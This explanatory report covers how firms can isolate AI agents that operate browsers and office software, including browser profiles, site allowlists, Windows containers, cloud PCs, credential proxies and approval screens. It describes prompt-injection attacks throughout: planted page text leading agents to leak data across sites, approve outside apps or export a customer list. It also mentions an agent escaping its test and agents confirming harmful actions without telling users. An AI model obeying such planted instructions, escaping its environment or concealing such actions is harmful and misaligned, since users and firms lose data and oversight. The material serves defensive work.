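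Christodorescu and colleagues regard this as a case of the semantic gap, an old problem in computer security in which the place where a system can enforce a rule lacks the information the rule needs. They consider rules about clicks and keystrokes brittle. A guard could use another model to work out from each screenshot what the button does, but an outsider may have written part of the page, so that model could be misled in the same way as the agent.

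For websites, it is better to check the browser's requests than the agent's clicks. The browser generally has to send the site a request before anything changes there, and a request to send an email looks different from a request to save a draft. A research system called ceLLMate applies its rules to these requests. It needs the site's developers to supply information about what the requests mean, and Christodorescu and colleagues say that predicting the right rules from a plain-English task is still an open problem. This approach also doesn't cover what the agent does in a desktop program that works on local files.

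Another system, CSAgent, generates policies for graphical apps by analysing their source code. *Secure and Efficient Access Control for Computer-Use Agents via Context Space* (2025) acknowledges that this step may limit adoption, and that access control is less effective on the web because sites vary widely. The account manager's firm probably couldn't use this method for its CRM, since vendors of online software rarely give customers the source code.

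The firm can still limit the account the agent uses on screen, for example by letting it view CRM records but not export or edit them. This is again a limit on a role, because the account can view all 50 customers unless an administrator changes its permissions before each task. It also works poorly for webmail, where a user who can write a draft can normally send it. If the CRM has no connector, the firm could let the agent read the record on screen through a view-only account, but for the email it should keep using a connector that has no send action.

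## How can the browser separate the agent from other logged-in services?

If the CRM has no connector, the agent has to use the CRM's web pages, and the account manager's everyday browser is the riskiest place to do that. A browser keeps its cookies in a profile, along with saved passwords, history and extensions. Her usual profile holds her sessions for email, chat, the CRM and HR.

This is normally safe because browsers enforce the same-origin policy, which stops a script on one website from reading another site's pages. An origin is the scheme, host and port in a web address (for example https, crm.example and 443). The CRM and the HR system usually have different origins, so a malicious advert in one can't read the other. But the policy only restricts code in web pages. The account manager can copy a price from the CRM into an email, and so can an agent that operates her browser. *Agentic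 Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy* (Roesner and Kohlbrenner, 2026) concludes that in several products the policy is now only as strong as the agent's resistance to prompt injection.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner demonstrated an attack on OpenAI's Atlas in which a hostile page displayed another site inside a frame and contained a planted instruction. When the user asked for a summary of the page, the agent typed the framed site's content into a form, which sent it to the attacker. In tests in January and February 2026, Gemini in Chrome, Claude's extension and Perplexity's Comet also gave their agents the access this attack needs, although the researchers did not carry out the full attack on them.

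Wang, Chen and colleagues measured how often such leaks happen in *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers* (2026). In each run, an agent first handled private information on one simulated site, then visited another where an attacker had planted a request for it. Atlas leaked email data in 12 of 15 runs and HR data in 10 of 15. Comet with Claude Sonnet 4.6 leaked email data in 11 of 15 and HR data in 8 of 15. These rates are too high to dismiss, though they are rough because each pair of sites had only three runs.

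The leaked data came from the agent's record of its earlier steps, so closing the HR tab would not have helped. An agent needs a new conversation as well as a clean browser profile.

### Keeping the employee's logins out

The simplest separation is a logged-out mode. Atlas had one in which the agent used none of the browser's existing cookies and started without any logins, according to OpenAI's *Using Ask ChatGPT sidebar and ChatGPT agent on Atlas*. This mode is enough for looking up a customer's public address, but the agent can't read the renewal thread or the CRM record. The agent can still type anything from the account manager's request into a web page.

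An incognito window starts without the cookies from the employee's regular profile, but it doesn't separate the agent from any account the employee signs in to there. The third-party *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) warns that incognito does not isolate accounts if the extension and the login state are still available. It recommends a dedicated profile with only the accounts the task needs, no unlocked personal password manager, no unrelated tabs, and a controlled folder for downloads.

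For the renewal email, the account manager would sign in to mail and the CRM in the new profile and keep chat and HR in her old one. But if she uses single sign-on, the new profile also keeps her signed in to the identity service, so the agent can still open HR. The firm has to block that access separately, for example by requiring a fresh code for HR or blocking HR's address in the agent's profile. She should also leave browser sync off, since it may copy her saved passwords into the new profile.

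A separate profile also does not block other programs on the PC. An agent with a command shell may be able to reach the files of both profiles, and only a separate operating-system account would prevent this.

A temporary profile, which the harness deletes after each task, stops logins from building up. If the account manager signs in to a supplier's portal for one task, the next task starts without that login. She must sign in again every time, though, and some websites may treat a browser with no history as suspicious. *Broken Gates* (2026) tested four open-source agents against bot checks in an instrumented browser and in genuine Chrome. In Chrome, the agents used an incognito window, a new throwaway profile and an established profile with a history of ordinary use.

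The effect varied by agent. Turnstile, a Cloudflare bot check, treated the agent Browser-Use the same in every kind of browser and blocked another, OpenManus, in all of them, but a genuine Chrome browser made a difference for two others. A firm should therefore test temporary profiles on its own CRM before relying on them.

### Allowing some sites and blocking others

A site allowlist closes the single sign-on gap more directly. The list for the renewal task would contain mail, the CRM and the identity service's login page. If the agent tried to open the HR site, the browser would block it, even though the identity service would have signed the agent in.

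A list of allowed and blocked sites can apply to the agent alone or to the whole browser. Chrome has separate policies for the sites where its agent may and may not act, according to Google's *Gemini in Chrome*, so a firm can keep the agent out of the HR system without stopping the account manager from booking leave there. Morales's *Comet policies and controls* reports that Comet accepts more than 500 of the policies that Chrome and related browsers use, including lists of allowed and blocked addresses. These lists also restrict the employee, so they work best if the firm reserves Comet for agents.

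A list may also apply in one mode of a product but not another. Claude's extension normally checks each site before acting there. In auto mode, a classifier can approve an action instead, and the extension then skips its own check unless the user's permission rules deny Claude at least one site. The handbook therefore advises writing a deny rule for any site Claude must never use. By default, auto mode still blocks browser actions that could send page content, cookies or credentials to another origin.

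Even a list that works in every mode treats each site as a whole. It can't limit the agent to one customer's records in the CRM or stop it from copying CRM data into an email.

### Chrome's agent origin sets

Google has designed a narrower limit that separates reading from acting. *Architecting Security for Agentic Capabilities in Chrome* (Parker, 2025) describes two lists of origins that Chrome keeps for each session. The agent may only read from read-only origins, but it may read, click and type on read-writable ones. For the renewal email, the CRM would be read-only, mail would be read-writable, and HR would be on neither list.

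The design works as follows:

1. The model that plans the task proposes the sites it wants to use.
2. A separate gating function decides which of them are relevant. It doesn't see web content, so an instruction planted in a page can't reach it directly.
3. Chrome withholds content from other origins, including frames embedded in a page the agent is allowed to read.
4. If the agent wants to visit a new site, Chrome checks the site's relevance before opening it. It also restricts addresses the model has written itself to known public ones, because an address can carry data. A visit to `attacker.example/?price=400` would disclose the price.

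A misled agent could then take data only from sites on the two lists and put it only into sites on the read-writable list. But the relevance check still relies on a model's judgement. If the account manager pasted a poisoned email into her request, the gating function might mark the attacker's site as relevant, much as Noyan's classifier might grant the wrong permissions.

Parker acknowledged that the initial version of Google's design tracked only the read-writable set, so Chrome could not yet mark a site as one the agent may read but not change. Berschadski wrote in *Future Mode Part 2* (August 2026) that Chrome limits an agent to origins relevant to its task, but did not mention a separate read-only set. Roesner and Kohlbrenner found, also after the December announcement, that Gemini in Chrome could see framed content from another site. A firm shouldn't assume that it can make the CRM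 read-only in this way until Google confirms it.

*Prismata* (2026), a research system, makes the same distinction within a page. A model given only the task selects the kinds of content the task requires, and *Prismata* removes the rest before the page reaches the agent. The agent can read necessary content from outsiders, such as product reviews, but can't click on it. This could hide a planted comment when the task doesn't need comments. But in the renewal task, the agent needs the customer's message, so the planted instruction would remain visible.

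### How current products compare

OpenAI has moved away from a separate browser. Stan (2026) reported in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* that Atlas would close on 9 August. According to The Indian Express' *OpenAI to shut down ChatGPT Atlas browser*, its replacements are a Chrome extension, a browser in the ChatGPT desktop app and a remote browser on OpenAI's servers.

| Product and date | Logged-in sites the agent can use by default | Administrator controls |
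|---|---|---|
| Google, auto browse in Chrome (August 2026) | Those open in the employee's Chrome, with questions before some sensitive sites | On/off setting; allowed and blocked sites for the agent (May 2026) |
| OpenAI, Chrome extension (July 2026) | Those in the employee's Chrome profile, with a question for each new site | List of approved sites |
| OpenAI, browser in the desktop app (July 2026) | None until the employee signs in or imports cookies | Can block the import |
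| Anthropic, Claude in Chrome (August 2026) | Those in the employee's Chrome profile, with site checks that auto mode may skip | List of approved sites |
| Microsoft, Edge with Copilot (February 2026) | More limited agent features than the Chrome products | General lists of allowed and blocked sites |
| Perplexity, Comet (February 2026) | Those the employee has signed in to in Comet | General lists of allowed and blocked sites |

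The entries for Edge and Comet are the oldest, and both browsers may have changed since Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested them. The availability of Google's auto browse is also unclear. Google announced it for eligible Workspace customers in the United States, but in May 2026 its help page still listed the feature as unavailable to managed users, whose accounts a firm's administrator controls.

Roesner and Kohlbrenner warn particularly against Claude's extension, because it can insert its own code into web pages. They found Edge, Brave and Firefox safer but less capable. The safest designs give the model limited information about a page, which is enough for a summary but not for most office tasks.

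Berschadski also promises that if an employee isn't authorised to export some data, her agent won't be either. That stops the agent from exceeding the employee's access, but the agent can still use all of that access.

### Attaching to a browser that is already running

A program can also bypass a separate profile through Chrome's debugging connection. Anything that can reach the connection's port can inspect pages, run commands and operate tabs, according to Browserless' *How to Use Chrome Remote Debugging and When to Go Further*, which advises never exposing the port to a public network.

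Chrome's restriction on debugging the default profile encourages developers to give the agent its own data folder, which segregation requires anyway. Harris explains that a program using the older commands must now name a folder other than the default, for which Chrome uses a different encryption key. Copying the account manager's profile into that folder should therefore not make her cookies usable there.

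Chrome's newer remote debugging connection, which the user must approve, still gives an agent access to her live profile. The agent is then no longer confined to the profile the firm prepared for it, and a site list in a browser extension doesn't apply to a program that controls the browser directly. Chrome has an administrator policy that turns off remote debugging, and a firm that relies on separate profiles should probably use it for everyone except developers.

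An agent's own browser also needs protection, because if its debugging port is open, another program on the PC may be able to use the mail and CRM sessions in it.

### Sessions tied to one device

Device-bound session credentials protect against cookie theft. When the account manager signs in, her browser creates a pair of cryptographic keys and keeps the private one in the PC's secure hardware. The website stores the public key and issues a short-lived cookie. To renew the cookie, the browser must prove that it has the private key. A thief who copies the cookie to another computer can't renew it, so the stolen session stops working when the cookie expires.

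A stolen cookie may still work until it expires, and this protection exists only on sites that support it, so TechWyse's *Google Brings Gemini-Powered Auto Browse and Shadow IT Detection to Chrome Enterprise* slightly overstates the case in claiming that it makes stolen cookies useless. The protection would still have helped against the malicious add-on that copied an account manager's credentials, if those credentials were protected cookies.

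Binding the session cookie to the PC does not protect against a misled agent on that PC. The agent can open the CRM through the browser without stealing the cookie, and the browser will renew the session as if the account manager had opened the page herself. The binding gives the CRM stronger evidence that the request came from her PC, but doesn't help it tell whether she or the agent made the request.

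### Tests of isolation inside the browser

Wang and colleagues built SOPGuard, a defence that labels data with its origin. If the agent tries to write labelled data into a site with a different origin, the browser stops and asks the user. In their tests, SOPGuard reduced the leak rate to zero. Tasks took 2% to 6% longer, and the agent's scores did not measurably fall.

However, a rule based on origins does not suit office work well. SOPGuard would interrupt the agent writing the renewal email, even though it has a legitimate reason to copy a price from the CRM into mail. It would allow an agent to copy one customer's price from an old email into a message to another customer, because the data stays within the mail site.

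*SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection and proposes labeling the parts of a page instead of whole sites. One label records whether an outsider could have written the part, and another records which sites may receive it. SPIDES hides untrusted or confidential text from the agent behind a placeholder. If the agent asks to see untrusted text, it can still read and plan, but it needs the user's approval before it clicks anything on a site where they may have an account.

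The researchers tested SPIDES with five models on 28 simulated websites, using 56 ordinary tasks and 56 attacks. To make the test harsh, they let the attacker choose what a model did next whenever the model had seen text from the attacker. They also tested UCM, an earlier defence that hides text written by a site's users.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Approvals per completed task |
|---|---|---|
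| SOPGuard | 53.2% to 73.2% | 0.22 |
| UCM | 4.6% to 6.8% | None |
| SPIDES | 0% | 1.84 |

These figures don't contradict the zero reported by Wang and colleagues, because many of the new attacks stayed within one site or triggered an action without moving data. They also don't measure how often real attacks would succeed, since real models ignore many planted instructions.

SPIDES completed 67.1% to 86.1% of the ordinary tasks, depending on the model. For three of the five models, SOPGuard or an undefended agent completed more.

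The zero follows from the design only if the labels are correct, and each website's operators have to supply them. The researchers also assumed a user who always recognises an unsafe request for approval. The account manager would face such a request in the renewal task. Once the agent has read the customer's email, SPIDES treats the agent as possibly compromised, and would stop for approval before typing the contract price into the draft unless the CRM's label allowed mail to receive that price.

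### A profile signed in only to mail and the CRM

Suppose the firm can't use connectors and gives the agent its own profile for the renewal task. The table counts service-action pairs and disclosure routes the same way as before.

| Set-up | Pairs of service and action | Disclosure routes |
|---|---|---|
| Everyday profile | 16 | 12 |
| New profile, mail and CRM opened through single sign-on | 16 | 12 |
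| The same, with the identity service refusing chat and HR | 8 | 4 |
| The same, with only mail, the CRM and the login page allowed | 8 | 2 |
| The same, with the CRM read-only | 5 | 2 |

A new browser profile doesn't separate the agent from other services if single sign-on can log it back in to all of them. The site list stops the agent from sending data out through web pages and from following password-reset links to outside accounts. The agent can still move data from the CRM into email and from old emails into new ones.

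The criminal using the customer's mailbox can ask for the customer list, and the agent can export it from the CRM and attach it to a reply without leaving the two permitted sites. Making the CRM read-only might not prevent this, because an export only reads records. SPIDES has a related weakness, because its labels can allow or forbid the whole mail site but can't always distinguish the right recipient from the wrong one.

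*ceLLMate* (2025) would be more useful here because it checks the browser's requests instead of the agent's clicks. It ties the rules for one task to a browser session that only the agent uses. The rules can block the CRM's export if it has a recognisable request. But Zverev and colleagues point out that ceLLMate does not track whether planted text influenced a request the rules allow, so the agent could still put a misleading price in the draft.

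Data can also flow from mail to the CRM. Without a read-only limit, a planted message could get the agent to change the contract's end date or save the attacker's text as a note on the customer's record, where a colleague's agent might read it weeks later. Deleting the profile after the task would not remove the note.

Some attacks don't need to move any data at first. In *The Agent Clicks Approve*, Hossen (2026) asked agents to read and summarise a page about a billing export. A note on the page claimed that the work was blocked until someone cleared an access review, and told the reader to choose the default positive option. A link led to a real approval screen on another site in the test, where the agent gave an outside app access to the user's account. In a second scenario, the agent registered an address to receive future billing events from the service.

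The agents, using Claude Haiku 4.5 or GPT-5.5, did this in all 73 attack runs and in none of the 92 runs where the note was harmless. When Haiku was told that only the user's task could authorise an approval, 7 of 10 attacks on the approval screen still succeeded. Hossen's test server never asked anyone to log in again, so a real service that does might have stopped some of the attacks.

A mail service's own approval screen could easily be on the agent's allowlist. If the account manager's agent approved an app there, the app could keep reading her mailbox after the harness deleted the browser profile.

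Hossen also tested a check in the service that compared each request with the approvals the task allowed. The check rejected the attacker's request in all 70 runs, and the agent completed all 73 control runs in which the user had asked for the action. Like PAuth, this check requires the service to receive a description of the task. But many business mail services already let administrators stop employees from approving outside apps, and the account manager doesn't need to approve apps to write a renewal email.

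## What do separate accounts, virtual machines and cloud PCs isolate?

If an agent can run commands, a separate browser profile may not keep it out of the rest of the account manager's PC. To keep it out, the firm can have the operating system restrict the agent's program, give the agent its own account on the PC, or move it to another machine.

The table compares six arrangements, roughly in order of how strongly they separate the agent from the employee. A micro-VM is a small virtual machine (VM) that starts quickly and holds little beyond what it needs to run code. A cloud PC is a full VM that runs in a data centre and is operated over the internet by a person or an agent. The entries assume that the set-up is typical and the separation works.

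| Arrangement | Her screen and clipboard | Her files | Her browser sessions | Local network | Cost in convenience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Process isolation | Depends on the rules | Only folders the rules allow | Out of reach if the rules exclude her browser | Depends on the rules | Low, but a task fails if a rule is missing |
| Separate account and desktop session | Out of reach | Folders she shares, and those open to every user | None until someone signs in | Usually within reach | She has to sign in again and share files |
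| Micro-VM | Out of reach | Only what the developer passes in | None | Depends on the set-up | Of little use for ordinary desktop apps |
| Full VM | Screen out of reach, clipboard often shared | Any shared folders | None until someone signs in | Often within reach | Uses a lot of memory and needs its own updates |
| Cloud PC | Out of reach, unless a remote connection shares the clipboard | Only those she uploads or keeps online | None until someone signs in | Out of reach, unless the firm connects it | Fees, licences and moving files |
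| Separate device | Out of reach | Only those she copies or keeps online | None until someone signs in | Within reach on the office network | Another computer to buy and maintain |

The order isn't strict. A spare laptop on the office network may reach file servers that a cloud PC can't. A full VM can be less separate than it looks, because people share folders and the clipboard with it for convenience. Windows Sandbox, a temporary VM that comes with the business editions of Windows, shares the clipboard and network connection by default.

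Process isolation and separate accounts both depend on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which all programs on the PC share. Code that exploits a flaw in the kernel may get past either. A VM has its own kernel. The hypervisor, which runs VMs with help from the processor, keeps that kernel separate from the PC's. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) gives this separation as a reason for adding micro-VMs to Windows, since research shows that AI models are becoming capable of escaping sandboxes.

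### A separate account on the same PC

In November 2025, Microsoft began offering a feature called agent workspace to testers of early Windows versions. It gives an agent its own Windows account and desktop session, so the agent can click and type in one app while the employee works in another. The feature is off by default, according to Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025). Only an administrator can turn it on, and it then applies to everyone who uses the PC.

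The agent's account can't read the employee's user folder, except for Documents, Downloads, Desktop, Music, Pictures and Videos. In the first previews, turning the feature on let an agent read and change files in all six. Since a December 2025 update, Windows by default asks the employee first, and she can set each agent's access to "always", "ask every time" or "never".

The account manager's choice applies to all six folders together. If she lets the agent read a letter template in Documents, it can also read the customer list she exported to Downloads last quarter. Chrome normally keeps its cookies in a different part of her user folder, so the agent shouldn't be able to copy her sessions. The agent doesn't need her permission to use apps installed for all users or to open folders that every account on the PC can open, such as the public ones.

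Windows can also run local connectors in the agent's session. These connectors have no direct access to the employee's credentials, settings or open windows, but they can use the internet. If a connector needs her files, Windows asks her permission, and her answer applies to the app that uses the connector. Microsoft warns that every other connector in that app then gets the same access. If the account manager shares her files with a connector that fills in templates, a second connector in the same app could read the customer list and send it out.

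A separate account causes minor inconveniences. In the preview, the PC wouldn't sleep during an active Copilot conversation, and an employee who tried to shut down might see a warning that someone else was still using the PC. Employees also have to sign in again to any service the agent needs.

Microsoft promised in *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) to defend the security boundaries that agent workspace relies on under its usual criteria for security fixes, so a way around them should count as a vulnerability for Microsoft to fix. But agent workspace was still experimental in October 2026, according to ilSoftware.it's *Windows 11 mette gli agenti AI in sandbox*.

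### Microsoft Execution Containers

Microsoft announced a broader system, Microsoft Execution Containers (MXC), in June 2026 and released it on 7 October. A developer lists the files and network destinations that a piece of software needs, and MXC enforces the list. The software can't edit the list, so a misled agent can't grant itself more access.

The release announcement, *Microsoft Execution Containers*, gives the example of a coding agent that may change a website's files but only read the server's settings. If the agent tries to change the settings to finish faster, MXC should block the change, whether it comes from the model or an add-on.

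MXC offers four kinds of container. Process containers and session containers provide the first two arrangements in the table, a third runs Linux tools on Windows, and the fourth is a still-experimental micro-VM, according to Clubic's *Microsoft veut empêcher les agents IA de faire n'importe quoi*.

A process container suits a single tool. For example, a skill that formats renewal quotes might be allowed to read one template folder and write to one output folder, with no network access. If the skill also contained code to steal access tokens from the PC, that code could not read the tokens or send them to anyone.

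It can be difficult to list everything a tool needs, and the tool stops working if the list is too short. MXC therefore has a learning mode, which enforces the list and records what it blocks, and a permissive mode, which records the same attempts but allows them. The permissive mode is useful for testing, but if a developer forgets to turn it off, MXC will keep allowing attempts that the list should block.

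A session container gives the agent its own account, desktop and clipboard, so it can't type into the employee's windows or show her a fake window. Microsoft said in June, and Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to keep your AI agents from going rogue* (2026) reported in July, that the first release would support only non-interactive sessions. Such a session would probably be no use to an agent that has to click through the CRM's web pages.

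That restriction no longer seems to apply. Clubic reports that agents in the released session containers can interact with apps, and ilSoftware.it describes these containers as the option for agents that need a graphical interface. Both are press accounts, so a firm that depends on this capability should test it first. Session containers need a slightly newer Windows build than process containers.

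The network rules also need testing. In August, a copy of Microsoft's code repository still listed filtering by host as unsupported on Windows, but the October announcement lists network destinations among the things developers can control.

An app that supports MXC may put only part of an agent in a container. Microsoft's *Build and run agents locally on Windows* describes a coding agent that runs in the user's session, with containers only for its tool calls and the code it executes. Anything the harness does outside the containers still runs with the user's access. *Ring-0 by Default* found a similar gap in coding agents' permission checks.

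MXC also works only with apps whose developers have adopted it. Codex and GitHub Copilot supported it at release, and Claude Code was due to add support later.

Companies will eventually be able to add their own limits through Intune, Microsoft's device-management service. An administrator can block a folder or make it read-only or read-write, either for all known agents that use MXC or for particular ones. *MXC Containment Policies To Control AI Agent Permissions And Access* (Nair, 2026) reports that in November these policies were still in private preview and covered only process isolation. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026), a review of that month's device-management announcements, advises against basing a rollout plan on private previews. Until these policies are ready, a firm that wants process isolation mostly depends on the limits each developer has chosen.

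On a Mac, MXC offers process containers, which use Apple's Seatbelt sandbox, but not session containers. InfoQ (2026) reported in June that macOS support was experimental, though Clubic's October article lists it without that caveat. A firm can also give the agent a second macOS account or a VM, but it has to set these up itself.

### Cloud PCs for agents

Windows 365 for Agents moves an agent's work from the employee's machine to a cloud PC. Each cloud PC has its own desktop, so the agent can operate office applications that have no connector. The service became generally available in the week of 1 June 2026, after a preview in the United States, according to schneider.im's *Microsoft Windows 365 for Agents*.

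Help Net Security's *Windows 365 for Agents brings managed cloud PCs to autonomous workflows* explains that an agent takes a cloud PC from a shared pool, completes its task and returns the machine. A firm manages these PCs with the same tools it uses for employees' PCs. It can also set Entra, Microsoft's identity service, to block an agent's cloud PC that doesn't meet the firm's security rules.

Windows 365 for Agents costs $0.40 per hour of use, plus $5 a month for a PC that is always available, according to Licensing School's *GA of Windows 365 for Agents*. If 20 account managers each gave their agents ten six-minute tasks a day, the agents would use 20 hours and cost the firm $8 a day in hourly charges. This excludes the licences the firm also needs for Intune and for Agent 365, Microsoft's service for managing agents. For the account managers, the extra work of moving files to and from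 the cloud PC is probably a bigger drawback than the price.

Microsoft presents the cloud PC as a disposable machine that contains the damage from a compromised agent. Microsoft's *Windows 365 at Ignite 2026* (2026) describes two features that weaken that separation for convenience. One, in preview, lets agents on cloud PCs use applications on the firm's premises. This helps if the CRM is an old program on an office server, but it gives a misled agent a path back into the company network. The agent uses its own identity there, so the firm can at least limit which applications it opens.

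The other feature, in private preview, keeps an agent's cloud PC between tasks. This suits long-running work, but logins and files from earlier tasks can build up on the machine.

### Keeping credentials and network rules out of the agent's hands

A container or VM doesn't protect the tokens stored inside it from a malicious add-on running there. Cowork's remote sessions address this with two controls outside the environment.

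In a remote session, the harness runs in a temporary sandbox on Anthropic's servers. As in Anthropic's hosted agent service, a proxy (a program that passes requests on) keeps the connectors' credentials out of the sandbox. When the agent reads the customer's record, the call works as follows:

1. The harness sends the request out of the sandbox without the account manager's CRM token.
2. The proxy adds the token and forwards the request to the CRM.
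3. The CRM checks the token and returns the record, which the proxy passes back to the sandbox.

An attacker who took over the sandbox could still send requests through the proxy during the session, and the proxy would add the token to any request it allowed. This misuse should end with the session, whereas a stolen token might be usable for weeks, but the proxy doesn't reduce what the CRM lets the agent read during the session.

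The other control, egress control, routes all traffic from the sandbox through a second proxy, which forwards it only to approved destinations. Clinton stresses that the sandbox must not be able to reconfigure or bypass this proxy. If the list of destinations were a settings file inside the sandbox, an attacker could plant an instruction telling the agent to add the attacker's server to the list before sending the data.

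Even if the firm has chosen every domain the agent can reach, an attacker could receive data through one where anyone can open an account. If the allowed domains include a public file-storage service, for example, the agent could upload the customer list to the attacker's account there. Clinton's argument that an attacker would have nowhere to receive data is too optimistic for such domains. A short list of allowed domains is therefore much safer than a long one. The renewal task may not need any, because the connector calls go through the credential proxy, but the agent could still send data out through a connector that can send email.

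Clinton reports that Anthropic also runs an internal agent in temporary VMs kept apart from the company's production keys and accounts, and that by July 2026 this agent wrote more than half of the code that Anthropic's staff submitted for review. This suggests that isolation needn't slow an agent down much, though the figure comes from the company itself, and code is easier to move into a VM than an employee's email and office files.

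### When the remote agent reaches back to the PC

Part of Cowork runs outside its remote sandbox. To work with local files, the browser or the screen, Cowork needs its desktop app, which accesses the employee's machine directly. Clinton says a firm has to secure both the execution environment, which may be remote, and a local bridge to files and the screen.

Suppose the account manager's firm has a mail connector but none for the CRM. The agent reads the email thread from the remote sandbox, with both proxies in place. For the CRM record, it uses the browser on her PC, where she is already signed in to everything. Anthropic's sandbox controls don't cover that browser. The CRM accepts her own cookie instead of a token held by the proxy, and the browser's traffic leaves her PC without passing through the sandbox's egress proxy.

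A missing connector can therefore undo much of the isolation mid-task. The firm could prevent this by turning off browser and screen use for employees who only need connectors. The agent would then have to stop and report that it couldn't read the CRM.

If she lets the agent read a local folder through the bridge, the contents can also reach the remote session, even though the sandbox has no access to her disk. She should share a folder that contains only the files for the task.

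### Documented isolation failures

Isolation can fail when the rules are looser than the developer intended, exposing files or network connections that were meant to be off limits. In the June preview of MXC, Microsoft warned that the policies its software generated had known faults. InfoQ reported that some were too permissive and that Microsoft's documentation advised against treating MXC profiles as security boundaries yet. MXC has since left preview, but ilSoftware.it still cautions that the protection varies with the type of container and how each product uses it.

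An agent can also escape its environment and harm another company, as happened to WorkOS when the ARTEX agent got out of its test.

In other cases the boundary holds, but something valuable is on the wrong side of it, like the credentials in Anthropic's early hosted design.

Clean-up can also fail. In the agent workspace preview, some firms found that device-management profiles for agent accounts stayed on the PC after the agent had finished. Microsoft said it was working on a fix. The leftover profiles were probably harmless, but a firm that relies on temporary accounts should check that Windows removes them.

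### Signing the isolated agent in to the same accounts

Even perfect isolation of the PC doesn't protect data that the agent can reach through online services. Suppose the firm gives the account manager's agent a cloud PC, and she uses single sign-on there to give the agent access to her mail and the CRM. The agent can no longer read her Downloads folder, clipboard or open tabs. But the same sign-on also lets it open her chat and HR services, just as it could on her own PC.

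The table counts service-action pairs and disclosure routes as before.

| Where the agent works | Logins | What it can reach on her PC | Pairs of service and action | Disclosure routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her everyday browser | Hers, already open | Her browser, and whatever its other tools allow | 16 | 12 |
| Its own Windows account | Hers, through single sign-on | Folders she shares, and those open to every user | 16 | 12 |
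| A cloud PC | Hers, through single sign-on | Nothing | 16 | 12 |
| A cloud PC where the identity service refuses chat and HR | Hers, for mail and the CRM | Nothing | 8 | 4 |
| A remote sandbox with no local bridge or web access, and connectors that only read mail, create drafts and read the CRM | Tokens that a proxy holds | Nothing | 3 | 0 |

Over the first three rows, the agent gradually loses all access to the PC, but its access to the services stays the same. The criminal in the customer's mailbox could still get the customer list, because exporting and emailing it don't involve her PC.

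The agent may also regain access to her files. Many firms sync employees' Documents folders to online storage, which the agent can open from the cloud PC through the same single sign-on. A malicious add-on running on the cloud PC could no longer search her workstation's disk, but it could try to copy the session cookies created when she signed in on the cloud PC.

An isolated agent can weaken a protection the firm already has. Many firms let employees open work email only from a PC that meets their security rules. Nair points out that an employee whose PC fails this check might ask an agent to fetch information from her inbox. If the agent runs on a cloud PC that passes the check, the contents of her email can reach the failing PC despite the rule.

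Still, a separate machine makes it easier to limit the agent's access to services. When the agent shares the account manager's PC and login, the identity service can't easily block the agent without blocking her too. It can recognise a cloud PC as a different device, so the firm can block HR and chat on the cloud PC while she still uses both on her own, as the fourth row shows.

For the renewal email, the last row is the best choice when both services have suitable connectors. The agent then needs no desktop, so a cloud PC would only add cost. The agent still needs limits on which emails and records it can read. If the CRM has no connector, a cloud PC with a view-only CRM account is a reasonable substitute, because it keeps the agent's clicks away from her other work.

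## When should a person approve an action?

An agent limited to one thread, one record and one draft needs no approvals, because the account manager sends the email herself. Many tasks need broader permissions. If she wants the agent to send the renewal email, or to change the contract date in the CRM afterwards, the harness can pause for her approval before either action.

Approval can stop a message from going out or a record from changing, but it can't undo a read. Suppose the agent opens a colleague's salary record and then drafts an email to a customer that mentions the salary. Refusing the email keeps the salary from the customer, but it could still turn up in a later draft. Limits on reading therefore have to come from permissions the firm sets in advance.

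### Choosing the approval points

Clinton wants human review of any destructive or irreversible decision when an agent's connectors bring in untrusted content. OpenAI recommends an independent check before an agent sends funds, changes records or contacts customers. Both consider whether the firm can reverse the action, how sensitive the data is, and whether the action affects anyone outside the firm. A workable rule is to require a person's approval for any action that the firm can't easily reverse or that sends sensitive data or a commitment outside the firm. Other actions can run without approval, and the firm can remove those the task never needs.

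| Action | Can the firm reverse it? | Sensitivity | Effect outside the firm | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read this customer's thread and record | No | Moderate | None | No question, but strict limits on what the agent can read |
| Save a draft | Yes, by deleting it | Moderate | None | No question |
| Send the renewal email | No | Moderate | The customer may rely on the price | Her approval each time |
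| Export the customer list | Only while every copy stays in the firm | High | None until the file leaves | Remove it, or ask before the export if a task needs one |
| Delete a record | Perhaps, from a backup | Varies | Usually none | Remove it, or ask each time if a task needs it |

Reading is an exception to the rule because, although a read can't be undone, asking about each one would produce far too many requests. If the agent also sends the email, the renewal takes six tool calls. An account manager who set ten such tasks a day would get 60 requests if every call needed approval, and ten if only sending did. Asking before a read makes sense only for unusually sensitive data, such as an HR file.

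The harness or the service has to apply the rule, because agents are poor judges of when to ask for approval. *SEAM* (2026) tested screen-operating agents on tasks where a fact they could read made the final confirmation harmful. In one set of tests, a DeepSeek model received the page containing that fact in every run, but it still confirmed in 39% to 87% of runs, depending on where the fact appeared. Agents that went ahead rarely told the user.

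### What a useful request shows

OpenAI advises showing reviewers the proposed effect, the affected resource and the destination, not just the name of a familiar service. Suppose the account manager has asked the agent to send the renewal offer, but the criminal's planted instruction has made the agent attach the customer list. The harness could ask for her approval in two ways.

| | A request that names only the service | A useful request |
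|---|---|---|
| Action | Use email | Send one email with one attachment |
| Data | Not shown | The full text, and a file containing 50 customers' records from the CRM |
| Recipient | Not shown | The buyer's full address, marked as outside the firm |
| Reason | Not shown | Her own instruction: "Send this customer the renewal offer" |

She would probably approve the request that names only the service, because she did ask for an email. The useful request lets her see that the attachment is unrelated to her instruction.

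Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, tested how much such detail helps. They asked 80 unpaid volunteers to judge 12 requests each from an agent doing office work, such as email, documents and procurement. Half the requests were unsafe. Some were unsafe only because of an earlier step, as when an agent sends an approved auditor a file it has built from data the user wanted kept private. Each of four groups saw a different screen:

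- With a short description of the action, people approved 55.0% of the unsafe requests.
- With the exact details of the action, they approved 43.3%.
- With those details, the user's original restriction and a log of every step, they approved 32.5%.
- With the same facts arranged around one statement of the consequence, they approved 24.2%.

Most of the improvement came from showing people more facts. The gap between the last two groups could be due to chance. With the fullest screen, people took about twice as long to decide as with the short description (33.2 seconds against 16.3) and approved slightly fewer legitimate requests (85.8% against 91.7%). They still approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests, in a test where half the requests were unsafe. At work, where unsafe requests are rare, they would probably be less alert.

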